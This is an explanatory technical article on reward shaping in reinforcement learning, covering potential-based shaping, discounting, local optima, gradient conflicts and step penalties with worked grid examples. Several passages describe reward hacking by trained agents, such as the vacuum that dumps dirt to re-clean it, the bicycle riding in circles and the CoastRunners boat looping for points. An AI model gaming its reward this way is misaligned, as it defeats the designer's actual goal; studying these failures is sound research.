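# Reward shaping and single-objective reward in reinforcement learning: redundant signals, local optima and conflicting gradients

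## Rewards, discounting and what counts as shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go and poker, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models.

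The simplest choice is to reward only the result, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. Learning from so little can be very slow, so designers often add rewards for making progress, staying upright or finishing quickly, which is called reward shaping. These additions can greatly reduce training time, but a poorly chosen one can produce a program that learns to collect the extra reward and never does the task. Some additions only repeat what the mathematics of the problem already contained.

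### A grid with a goal

An example is a four-by-four grid with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the top right. The state is the cell that the learning program, or agent, occupies. The agent has four actions, up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The goal is a terminal state, so reaching it ends the episode, and a new episode begins from the start. Training changes the policy, which is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The policy is usually a set of probabilities, and an untrained one might pick each direction a quarter of the time.

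Now pay 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so every episode that reaches the goal has a return of 1, whether it took six moves or six hundred. To make delay matter, most designers use a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

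With γ = 0.9, the shortest route, which takes six moves, earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A route of ten moves earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Discounting alone makes short routes worth more than long ones, although the reward has no term for speed.

A step penalty, which is a fixed negative reward for every step, can produce the same preference without discounting. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use this approach in a similar grid, with a penalty of −1. The return is then minus the number of moves, so the best policy reaches the goal in the fewest moves on average.

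### From reward to policy

Some learning methods use Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. In the cell just left of the goal, with γ = 0.9 and optimal play afterwards, moving right has a Q-value of 1. Bumping into the wall above delays the goal by one step, so its Q-value is 0.9. Stepping away delays it by two, so its Q-value is 0.81. An agent with these values can choose the best action by picking the one with the largest Q-value.

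Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a table of estimates and updates one entry after each move. It shifts the entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. If the table starts at zero, nothing in it changes until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. The entry for the final move then rises, and on later visits the value spreads back, cell by cell, towards the start.

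Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, often the weights of a neural network, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to those numbers raises the expected return fastest. The agent cannot compute that direction exactly, so it estimates it from experience. In the estimate that *Addressing Sparse Rewards*, a course chapter, starts from, the agent plays a batch of m episodes and averages over them:

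gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σ over episodes of [return × Σ over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)]

Here π(action | state) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π points in the direction that makes that action more likely. Each episode therefore contributes an update towards repeating its actions, scaled by the episode's return.

The return enters this formula only as a multiplier. If the return is R₁ + wR₂, where w is a weight, then the estimate is the gradient for R₁ plus w times the gradient for R₂. (The exact gradient splits in the same way, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives.) Adding a reward term to a policy gradient method therefore adds a second gradient vector to the first, and the two need not point in similar directions. The best achievable Q-values do not, in general, add in this way, since the policy that is best for one term may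 be poor for the other.

### Why designers add rewards

A reward is sparse if it arrives rarely, often only at the end of an episode, and dense if it arrives at most steps. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is sparse. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, illustrates the problem with sparse rewards using a self-driving car that is rewarded for avoiding accidents only after a whole trip. It compares the car to a student whose only graded assignment is the final exam.

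Until the agent first reaches the goal, every return is zero, and so is every gradient estimate. On the grid, 20 of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves lead from the start to the goal, so a random policy gets there in six moves about once in 200 tries, which is often enough to learn from. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, the shortest route takes 38 moves, and if episodes stop after 38, a random policy reaches the goal about once in two trillion episodes. Longer episodes help on an open grid, but they help much less where a wrong move ends the episode, as it does for a robot that falls over.

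The word "shaping" comes from animal trainers, who faced this problem long before programmers did. A dog that gets a treat only for fetching slippers on command may never get one. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, describes the usual solution: reward the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer keeps changing what earns a treat, so the dog eventually stops getting treats just for going into the closet. Parr doubts that constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms. In reinforcement learning, the extra reward typically stays in the formula from the start, so the agent can keep collecting it.

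### Task reward, shaping reward, composite reward

The task reward measures only the outcome the designer wants, and it is a single-objective reward when used alone. A shaping reward is anything added to the task reward to guide or speed learning. A composite reward is a weighted sum of several terms, whatever their purpose. Hahsler's *Reward Engineering* gives a simple example, in which the agent learns from the environment's reward plus an extra reward of its own, weighted by β.

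Not every term in a composite reward is shaping. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a self-driving car whose designer cares about both fuel costs and collisions. These objectives can conflict, since saving fuel discourages the burst of acceleration that might avoid a crash. But if the weights are right, any trade between them makes the drive as a whole better by the designer's own standard. A shaping term offers no such assurance, because an agent can earn more reward for, say, keeping to the middle of the lane while doing worse on everything the designer cares about.

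The distinction between task rewards and shaping rewards is not always clear, because the same term can be either. It depends on whether the designer wants what the term measures for its own sake. For example, a survival bonus, which is a fixed reward for every step that has not ended in failure, is a task reward when the goal is to keep a pole balanced, but a shaping reward when the goal is to walk somewhere.

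### Three ways to fail

An agent trained on a badly chosen reward may fail at its task because the reward changes which policy is optimal, because training gets stuck in a local optimum, or because gradients conflict. These faults can look much the same from the outside, but each can occur without the others.

A changed optimum means that the best policy under the shaped reward is not the best policy for the task. In Parr's example, a robot footballer with an added reward for getting to the ball vibrates against it and never tries to score. Knox gives a version for the grid, with a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. For an agent in the cell next to the goal, with γ = 0.9, entering the goal gives a return of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping away and back forever gives 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. The best policy therefore never enters the goal.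 The learning is working correctly, since Q-learning on so small a grid will find this policy and it is the best one for the reward as written. There can be no gradient conflict either, because the reward has only one term.

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a distant policy is better. A car that drives badly and pays a heavy penalty for collisions may learn to stay parked, because each small increase in driving brings more crashes, even though skilled driving would earn far more. For the grid version, put an exit worth 0.1 next to the start, and let the only route to the goal, worth 1, cross a bridge of three cells. Any wrong move on the bridge drops the agent into a pit, which costs 1 and ends the episode. Ignore discounting. If the policy makes the right move on each cell of the bridge with probability q, an attempt to cross is worth

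q³ − (1 − q³) = 2q³ − 1

on average. For random moves q is 1/4, and the attempt is worth about −0.97. Crossing beats the exit only when q is above roughly 0.82. An agent that has settled on the exit loses reward by trying the bridge slightly more often, and because it never stands on the bridge it gets no practice there. Yet the reward is exactly right. It has a single term, it measures only outcomes, and the policy that earns the most is the one that crosses to the goal.

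A gradient conflict occurs when an update that raises one reward term lowers another. A walking robot rewarded for speed and penalised for energy use will often face one, since going faster takes more energy. Suppose the agent on the grid is next to the goal and makes a single decision, entering with probability p or otherwise staying put. Arriving earns a reward of 1, and moving incurs an energy penalty of 0.1. The expected arrival reward is p and the expected energy term is −0.1p, so their gradients are +1 and −0.1, which conflict at every value of p. The total gradient is always +0.9, so the agent climbs steadily to p = 1, which is also the best policy for arriving. The conflict makes the gradient towards the goal a tenth smaller but does no other harm. If the penalty were 1.2 instead, the total gradient would be −0.2, and the conflicting energy term would also change the best policy to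 staying put.

The right fix depends on which fault is present. More exploration or a better starting policy may get an agent across the bridge, but either would only make the agent with the changed optimum better at walking back and forth.

### The textbook advice, and why designers ignore it

The standard textbooks advise against most reward shaping. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig tell designers to base the performance measure on what they want to happen in the world rather than on how they think the agent should behave. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through behaviour that does not achieve what the designer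 wanted. They suggest instead giving a point for each clean square at each time step.

Knox and colleagues advise reward designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They point out that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, give almost the same advice. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good behaviour should put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates, where it gives the agent a head start without changing what counts as success.

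Another of Knox's grid rewards shows why the rule is sensible even when shaping seems to work. It gives a penalty of 1 for every move that does not lead towards the goal and nothing for moves that do. The best policy is now correct, since an agent that always heads for the goal is never penalised. But the reward depends on the designer's view of which moves lead to the goal. If that view is wrong, the agent will learn the mistake, and if someone moves the goal without changing the reward, the agent will keep heading for the old cell. A penalty of 1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal avoids both problems.

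Designers ignore this advice mostly because the agent may learn nothing from a sparse task reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid runner, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards without that guarantee. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the designer sees only the faster learning. Comparing the task return with the shaped return would expose the problem, but this requires a separately defined task reward. Knox says that, in practice, most reinforcement learning problems have only one reward function, and it is already shaped.

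## The bicycle that rode in circles and the rule for safe shaping

The best-known case of shaping gone wrong involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. A beginner that keeps falling over will not reach such a goal by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards it but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

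Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre of progress, and ignore discounting. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and moves 60 metres away, without a penalty, during the other half. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 once. Circling earns more than that in 17 laps, and the agent can continue for as long as it stays upright. The reward has changed which behaviour is optimal, as it did for Knox's grid agent that steps back and forth beside the goal, so a better learning algorithm would only have circled more reliably.

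The natural fix is to penalize riding away from the goal. Toryn Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row leading up to a goal, in slides on the theorem that Ng and colleagues proved a year after the bicycle paper. Every step has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each step forward gives a bonus of 3. Three steps forward and three steps back then give a net reward of 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 3, so an agent that shuttles back and forth forever collects more reward than one that finishes. If each step back has an extra penalty of 3, the same round trip gives a net reward of −6.

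### Two more loops

The same fault can occur in a reward that was not added as shaping. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players. A rule about which shaping rewards are safe to add would not have helped, because the points were the only reward and the agent needed one for finishing the race.

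Human feedback can create loops too. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only reward came from a person pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. People press the reward key more often. In two earlier experiments, where people taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car out of a valley, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. Such feedback makes it likely that some route that ends where it began has a positive total reward, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward, so the agent may gain more by repeating the circuit.

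The discount factor γ determines how badly this distorts the result. An average reward of 0.5 per step, collected forever, is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 50 when γ is 0.99 but only about 1.7 when γ is 0.7. Knox and Stone fitted models to the feedback of 19 trainers in the car task and trained agents on those models at a range of discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible and collected more of the predicted human reward than they did with γ = 0. In a separate grid experiment with live trainers, 86.6% created positive circuits.

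Steep discounting avoids the problem, but an agent that values only the next reward cannot work out a route from approval given only at the goal, so the trainer has to judge individual moves. Knox and Stone also avoided the problem by sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal instead of ending the episode, so that finishing no longer cut off future reward. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1.

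### The theorem

Ng and colleagues looked for additions that leave the best policy alone whatever the task. They start from a potential, written Φ, which is a function that gives every state a score. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

So the agent receives the discounted score of the state it enters and pays back the score of the state it leaves.

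The theorem has two halves. The first is sufficiency: with any shaping reward of this form, a policy is optimal for the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal for the original one. The second is necessity, and it comes with a qualification. Any other addition may produce a suboptimal policy *unless* the designer makes further assumptions about the task. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also safe, but that guides nobody anywhere.)

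Shaping rewards that don't come from a potential can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose there is no discounting and two routes join the same two states, but one earns 1 more in shaping reward than the other. No potential could produce that gap, because the shaping rewards it gives add up to the same total on every route between the same two states. If the task's own reward makes the less favoured route better by 0.5, the shaped agent will still take the other one.

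A designer who already knows the task has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies, and potentials are only some of them. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 5 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the expected return unchanged. If the odds were nine to one for the first outcome, the same change would add 4 on average each time the agent took the action. Necessity therefore doesn't mean that every reward outside the formula does harm. A fixed step penalty, for instance, is harmless in some tasks and harmful in others.

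### The proof, and the last state of an episode

The proof of sufficiency needs only addition. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second. The same happens with every state in between, because the agent receives its potential on arrival and pays it on departure, at the same discount. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the sum out in full and gets

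shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no influence over the start state, so Φ(s₀) does not depend on the policy. The other term is zero if the last state has a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it also vanishes as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ approaches zero. The shaping then lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. For example, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the original.

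Setting the potential of terminal states to zero is important and easy to forget. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, each one move away. The first earns no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent is in a state with a potential of 0, so with shaping it earns 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. With γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, and the agent goes to the wrong state. This happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

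Cancelling the shaping reward on the final move does not fix this, although Grześ had once suggested it himself. The states just before the two endings can have different potentials, and that difference remains. The potential of the final state has to be zero. The same applies when a time limit cuts an episode off. The state the agent is in at that moment counts as terminal, so its potential must be zero for that episode, even if it is 50 when the agent passes through.

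### A loop with numbers

For example, four states A, B, C and D form a ring, with C nearest the goal. Their potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 3, and γ is 0.9. One lap from A looks like this.

| Move | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| C to D | 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3 | 0.81 | −2.673 |
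| D to A | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 0.729 | −2.187 |

The contributions sum to zero. The first two moves earn a positive shaping reward, which is the guidance the designer wanted, and the last two cancel it. If the designer kept the positive rewards and removed the negative ones, as in the first bicycle experiments, each lap would contribute 4.86 before further discounting, and looping forever would yield a discounted return of about 14.1.

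Starting from B gives a different total but gives the agent no reason to loop, because every policy that starts there receives the same total shaping reward of −3. Endless laps from B add up to −3, and so does riding from B to a goal with a potential of zero.

The table can also be used to check two common shortcuts. One is to leave out γ and use the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), as the reward while the agent still discounts. The four rewards are then 3, 3, −3 and −3, which sum to zero without discounting. Because the positive rewards come first and the negative ones are discounted more, a lap from A returns 3 + 2.7 − 2.43 − 2.187 = 1.083, and looping forever returns about 3.1. The plain difference equals the safe formula plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for every move, so it gives the agent a small extra reward for staying in states with a high potential.

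The other shortcut is clipping, which some training programs use to keep updates small. It limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping these shaping rewards turns them into 1, 1, −1 and −1, so a lap from A earns 0.361. The agent is again rewarded for going round in circles, even though the potential was fine and the designer applied the formula correctly.

### What happens to the gradient

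The telescoped sum also settles what potential-based shaping does to a policy gradient method. Write J(θ) for the expected return of a policy whose adjustable numbers are θ. With a potential of zero at the end of each episode,

J_shaped(θ) = J(θ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the start states. That average does not depend on θ, so its derivative is zero, and the exact policy gradient is the same with or without the shaping. It follows that the shaping term cannot conflict with the task reward in the exact gradient, since its own gradient is zero everywhere. It also follows that every local optimum stays exactly where it was.

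The second consequence is that this shaping can leave an agent stuck at a local optimum. In the earlier grid with a bridge, the agent could take an exit worth 0.1 or try to cross to a goal worth 1, with a penalty of 1 for falling. If the three cells of the bridge have potentials of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and everything else has a potential of zero, an agent that falls from the second cell has earned 0.2 twice on the way and loses 0.4 as it falls. An attempt to cross is therefore worth what it was before, and an agent that has settled on the exit still loses reward by trying the bridge slightly more often.

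So if this kind of shaping helps, it must help in some other way, possibly by changing the noise in the gradient estimate. An agent estimates the gradient from a sample of episodes, and shaping changes the individual estimates but not their average. Suppose the agent makes one choice, right or left, with equal probability, and earns 1 for right and 0 for left. If a single number θ controls the choice through a logistic curve, ∇ log π is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. Multiplying by the reward gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 for right and 0 for left, which averages 0.25.

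If the start state has a potential of 0.5, the shaped returns are 0.5 and −0.5, and the estimate is 0.25 after either move, so a single episode gives the exact answer. With a potential of 10, the returns are −9 and −10, and the estimates are −4.5 and 5. Their average is still 0.25, but the agent would need a very large batch to estimate it accurately. In methods that credit each action only with the rewards after it, shaping likewise subtracts the potential of the state where the agent acted. Subtracting such a number, called a baseline, is a standard way to reduce noise.

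A baseline cannot guide an agent that has never succeeded. On the twenty-by-twenty grid from the previous section, every failed episode would have a shaped return of −Φ(start), whether the agent got close to the goal or stayed in a corner, so an agent that learns from whole returns could not tell these episodes apart. A designer could make failures near the goal score better by leaving the potential in place when time runs out, but that remaining potential is the term that breaks the guarantee.

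Shaping guides the agent through learned estimates of value, an effect that the exact gradient doesn't capture. Q-learning updates its table during the episode, so a move to a state with a higher potential can raise an entry long before later shaping rewards cancel the gain. Many policy gradient methods also use a learned value function to judge each action. Early in training, that function can't yet predict the shaping reward, so the method doesn't subtract it and the reward affects the updates. Different early updates lead to different exploration, which may take the agent to a better local optimum.

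### Shaping as a first guess

For Q-learning, Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out exactly what the shaping does. Compare two agents with the same experience. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The size of the first agent's update depends on the error

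r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the task reward and max Q(s′, ·) is the largest estimate in the next state. The second agent's estimates already contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s), so its ordinary error, without any shaping reward, comes to the same number. The two tables therefore change by identical amounts throughout learning.

The agents also act alike, because adding Φ(s) to the value of every action in a state does not change the differences between those values, and almost all the usual methods of choosing actions depend only on those differences. Wiewiora names three: always taking the best action, taking it most of the time with occasional random moves, and choosing at random with higher probabilities for better actions. The result extends to Sarsa, the family of algorithms that Randløv and Alstrøm used for their bicycle.

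This brings potential-based shaping close to Sutton and Barto's advice that designers put their knowledge into the initial value estimates. For an agent that stores its values in a table, the two methods are equivalent, and Wiewiora recommends setting the table's initial values and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still help when states are continuous, because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's representation cannot express.

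The equivalence also shows that a safe potential can slow learning. If initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In a deterministic environment, optimistic initial values keep that time polynomial. A potential equivalent to poor initial values has the same effect as starting with them, and the theorem does not rule out such potentials.

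Ng and colleagues suggest using an approximation of each state's best achievable value as the potential, because using the exact value would make the optimal shaped value zero everywhere. One of their test grids gives a reward of -1 per step, and a move is guaranteed to go in the intended direction only 80% of the time. They roughly estimated the number of steps remaining from each cell as its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a guess by using the agent's own current value estimate as the potential.

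### What a constant shift can do

Adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change which states the designer prefers or what the best policy is, but it can determine whether the agent learns anything. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the underlying problem on a 25-by-25 grid. They used the exact optimal values as the potential, which in principle cannot be improved. The agent learned fast when its Q-table started at zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when the table started at 1 or −1.

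The reason lies in the first few updates. If every entry starts at the same value, Q₀, then trying an action for the first time raises its entry only when

shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

When the potential is the exact optimal value function, the shaped reward is zero for a correct move and negative for any other. If the initial Q-value, Q₀, is 1, the first update to each move lowers its value, so the agent has to try every move before the correct one stands out. If Q₀ is −1, an update can raise a wrong move's value above those of untried moves, and the agent will keep repeating it.

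Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward for each ordinary move, because γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. They set b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual reward per step. An entry then rises on the first try only if the original potential would have rewarded the move. For example, with γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and no reward per step, b is 0.05 and the shift is −1. In Wiewiora's terms, the shift cancels the bad starting value.

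They then tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and episodes of at most 250 steps. For each starting value, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps only with the matching shift. With the other shifts, its performance did not improve.

The results were more mixed when every step had a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and a starting value of zero, b is 1, so the shift lowers each non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero to preserve the best policy, so the shift adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, including in the cell the agent occupies when time runs out. Some runs converged very quickly, but in others the extra reward misled the agent during training, and it got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

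Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts with neural networks in place of tables, averaging ten training runs for each setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step. It learned faster and reached a better policy with b at or below zero than without shaping, but its performance stayed close to zero with any positive b. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step. Using the car's speed as the potential, the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1. It did best with b = 1, which cancels the −1 per step. Within each task, the optimal policy was the same for every agent compared.

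With some choices of potential, the formula can also penalize the agent for a small improvement when γ is below 1. If a state has a potential of 50 and γ is 0.99, moving to a state with a potential of 50.4 earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. From that first state, any gain in potential of less than about half a point looks like a step in the wrong direction until the agent has learned more about the future.

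### Potentials that change, and rewards for actions

The cancellation in the proof works only if each state's potential is the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. If the agent arrives at a potential of 5 and the program changes it to 3 before the agent leaves, 2 is left over. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas value estimates, measures of novelty and human feedback all change during training in current systems. Changing potentials can still preserve the best policy if the program uses the same value for a state on departure as it did on arrival, but Müller and Kudenko note that adjusting the initial Q-values once no longer reproduces the effect of the shaping.

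Designers often have advice about actions, such as "steer left here", and want to assign a potential to each pair of state and action. The natural formula is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum telescopes as before, but the term left over at the start is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's choice of a₀. The learned value of each action is therefore too low by exactly that action's potential. Suppose two actions are truly worth 1 and 0.8, and the advice gives the first a potential of 0.5 and the second a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0.5 and 0.8, so an agent that picks the larger value takes the worse action, even though the advice favoured the better one.

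The remedy is to add Φ(s, a) back when choosing an action, which restores the values 1 and 0.8. This correction matters for methods that turn an arbitrary reward into advice by learning a second value function and using its latest estimates as the potential. These methods need it even if that function starts at zero, because the shaped values end up offset by the final potential, which is no longer zero.

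Curiosity bonuses can also change which policy is optimal. They are intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, typically for reaching states it has seldom seen. The bonus for a state falls with each visit, so it depends on the agent's history and cannot be written as a fixed function of the state. If the bonus is not corrected, an agent may collect more reward by seeking new states than by finishing its task.

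One way to restore the guarantee is to keep a running total of the bonuses in each episode and subtract it on the last step, so that the net bonus is zero for every policy. With discounting, the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the number of steps between them. If γ is 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 500 steps earlier takes a penalty of 1/0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 152. The agent also needs to observe the running total, or it cannot predict the penalty. The best policy stays the same, but such large, late penalties can easily make learning harder than it was without the bonus.

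### Potentials from a vision-language model

Most of these results assume that someone can supply a useful potential, which is hard in a kitchen full of objects. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, get one from a vision-language model, a model that takes images and text. They show it two pictures of a simulated robot arm and a short description of the goal, and ask which picture is closer to success. A smaller model then learns to give the preferred images higher scores. The potential is this score mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps it below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Terminal states get a potential of zero. Whenever the scores change, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all its stored experience, so old potentials do not mix with new ones.

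Müller and Kudenko chose small models that run on a single graphics card, and their answers were often poor. They checked 10,000 ordered pairs of images for each of seven tasks. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave, where always naming the same position would score 49.5%. On the four simpler tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time.

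Over five runs per task, agents with shaping still learned faster than agents with only the sparse task reward, although the gain was slight on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. On the button-pressing task, where only 59.4% of the labels were correct, they even learned faster than agents with a hand-designed dense reward.

A more informative comparison is with a method that learns from the same kind of labels but adds the learned score directly to the task reward, without taking differences of potentials. It did about as well on two tasks, opening a window and a microwave. On three others (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch), it interfered with learning a good policy because errors in the labels had become part of the goal.

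Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. Shaping sped up learning once accuracy reached 60%. Below 50%, where the potential tends to steer the agent away from the goal, the agents started out worse than those without shaping. Yet even with every label wrong, they learned the task and ended up ahead of the agents trained on the sparse reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may have made the agents explore more, even when it pushed them in the wrong direction. That explanation is a guess, and agents might not recover as well in a task with a narrower path to the goal.

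## Reaching a goal quickly: when a step penalty repeats the discount

Designers often combine a fixed step penalty with a discount factor to make the agent reach the goal quickly. Whether the penalty does harm depends mostly on how an episode can end. If reaching the goal is the only way to finish, the penalty repeats what the discount already does. It changes the size of the returns but not which policy has the highest return.

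Suppose the agent enters the goal on move T and earns R for doing so, while every move, including the last, costs c. The penalties form a geometric series, so

return = γᵀ⁻¹R − c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = γᵀ⁻¹R − c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Grouping the terms that contain T gives

return = γᵀ × [R/γ + c/(1 − γ)] − c/(1 − γ)

The agent's actions don't affect the bracket or the last term, so the return is a positive multiple of γᵀ minus a constant. Arriving earlier therefore always raises the return, whatever the value of c. On the four-by-four grid, with γ = 0.9 and a goal reward of 1, the returns are as follows.

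| Moves to the goal | No penalty | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.12 | −4.10 |
| 8 | 0.48 | −0.09 | −5.22 |
| 10 | 0.39 | −0.26 | −6.13 |
| Never arrives | 0 | −1 | −10 |

With a step penalty of c = 0.1, the gap in return between six moves and ten grows from 0.20 to 0.39. The designer could get the same gap by dropping the penalty and raising the goal reward from 1 to 1.9. In general, a step penalty of c widens the gaps between returns as much as adding γc/(1 − γ) to the goal reward.

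The result also holds when chance affects the route, because the expected return is then the same multiple of the average of γᵀ. In a policy gradient method, the goal reward and the penalty each contribute a positive multiple of the same exact gradient, so they cannot conflict, and the penalty only makes the updates larger.

Without a discount, the return is R − cT, and the penalty is the agent's only reason to hurry.

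### Failure as a loss of later reward

Similar algebra applies when the agent wants the episode to continue. Suppose an agent balancing a pole earns r for every move until it drops the pole on move T. Its return is

r/(1 − γ) − γᵀ⁻¹ × r/(1 − γ)

The first term is the agent's return if it balances forever, and the second is the return it loses by failing. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, balancing forever gives a return of 100, and dropping the pole on move 50 loses about 61 of that. Adding a penalty of 10 for the drop increases the loss from every failure by 10% but leaves the policies in the same order.

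A fall penalty can change which policy is best if some ways of staying up earn more than others. Suppose a robot's careful gait earns 1 per move and never fails, while its quick gait earns 1.5 per move for 150 moves and then ends in a fall. With γ = 0.99, the careful gait is worth 100 and the quick one about 117. The discounted return already includes the effect of the reward lost by falling, but not damage such as a broken leg. A fall penalty can account for that damage, and here it would have to exceed about 76 to make the careful gait the better choice. A survival bonus can also change which policy is best, since it may make standing still worth more than walking.

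### A second way to end the episode

The redundancy argument fails if the agent can end the episode without reaching the goal. Let γ be 0.99, the goal reward 1 and the step penalty 0.1. The goal is 20 moves away, and a pit that ends the episode is one move away. Going to the goal returns about −1.0, while jumping into the pit returns −0.1, so the best policy is to jump. Without the step penalty, the goal would return 0.83 and the pit 0.

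In the regrouped formula, a step penalty has the same effect on the ranking as a bonus of γc/(1 − γ), here 9.9, for ending the episode in any way. The agent therefore behaves as if the goal were worth 10.9 and the pit, which is 19 moves closer, were worth 9.9. A penalty of 9.9 for falling into the pit would cancel the pit's bonus and restore the ranking that the discount alone gives.

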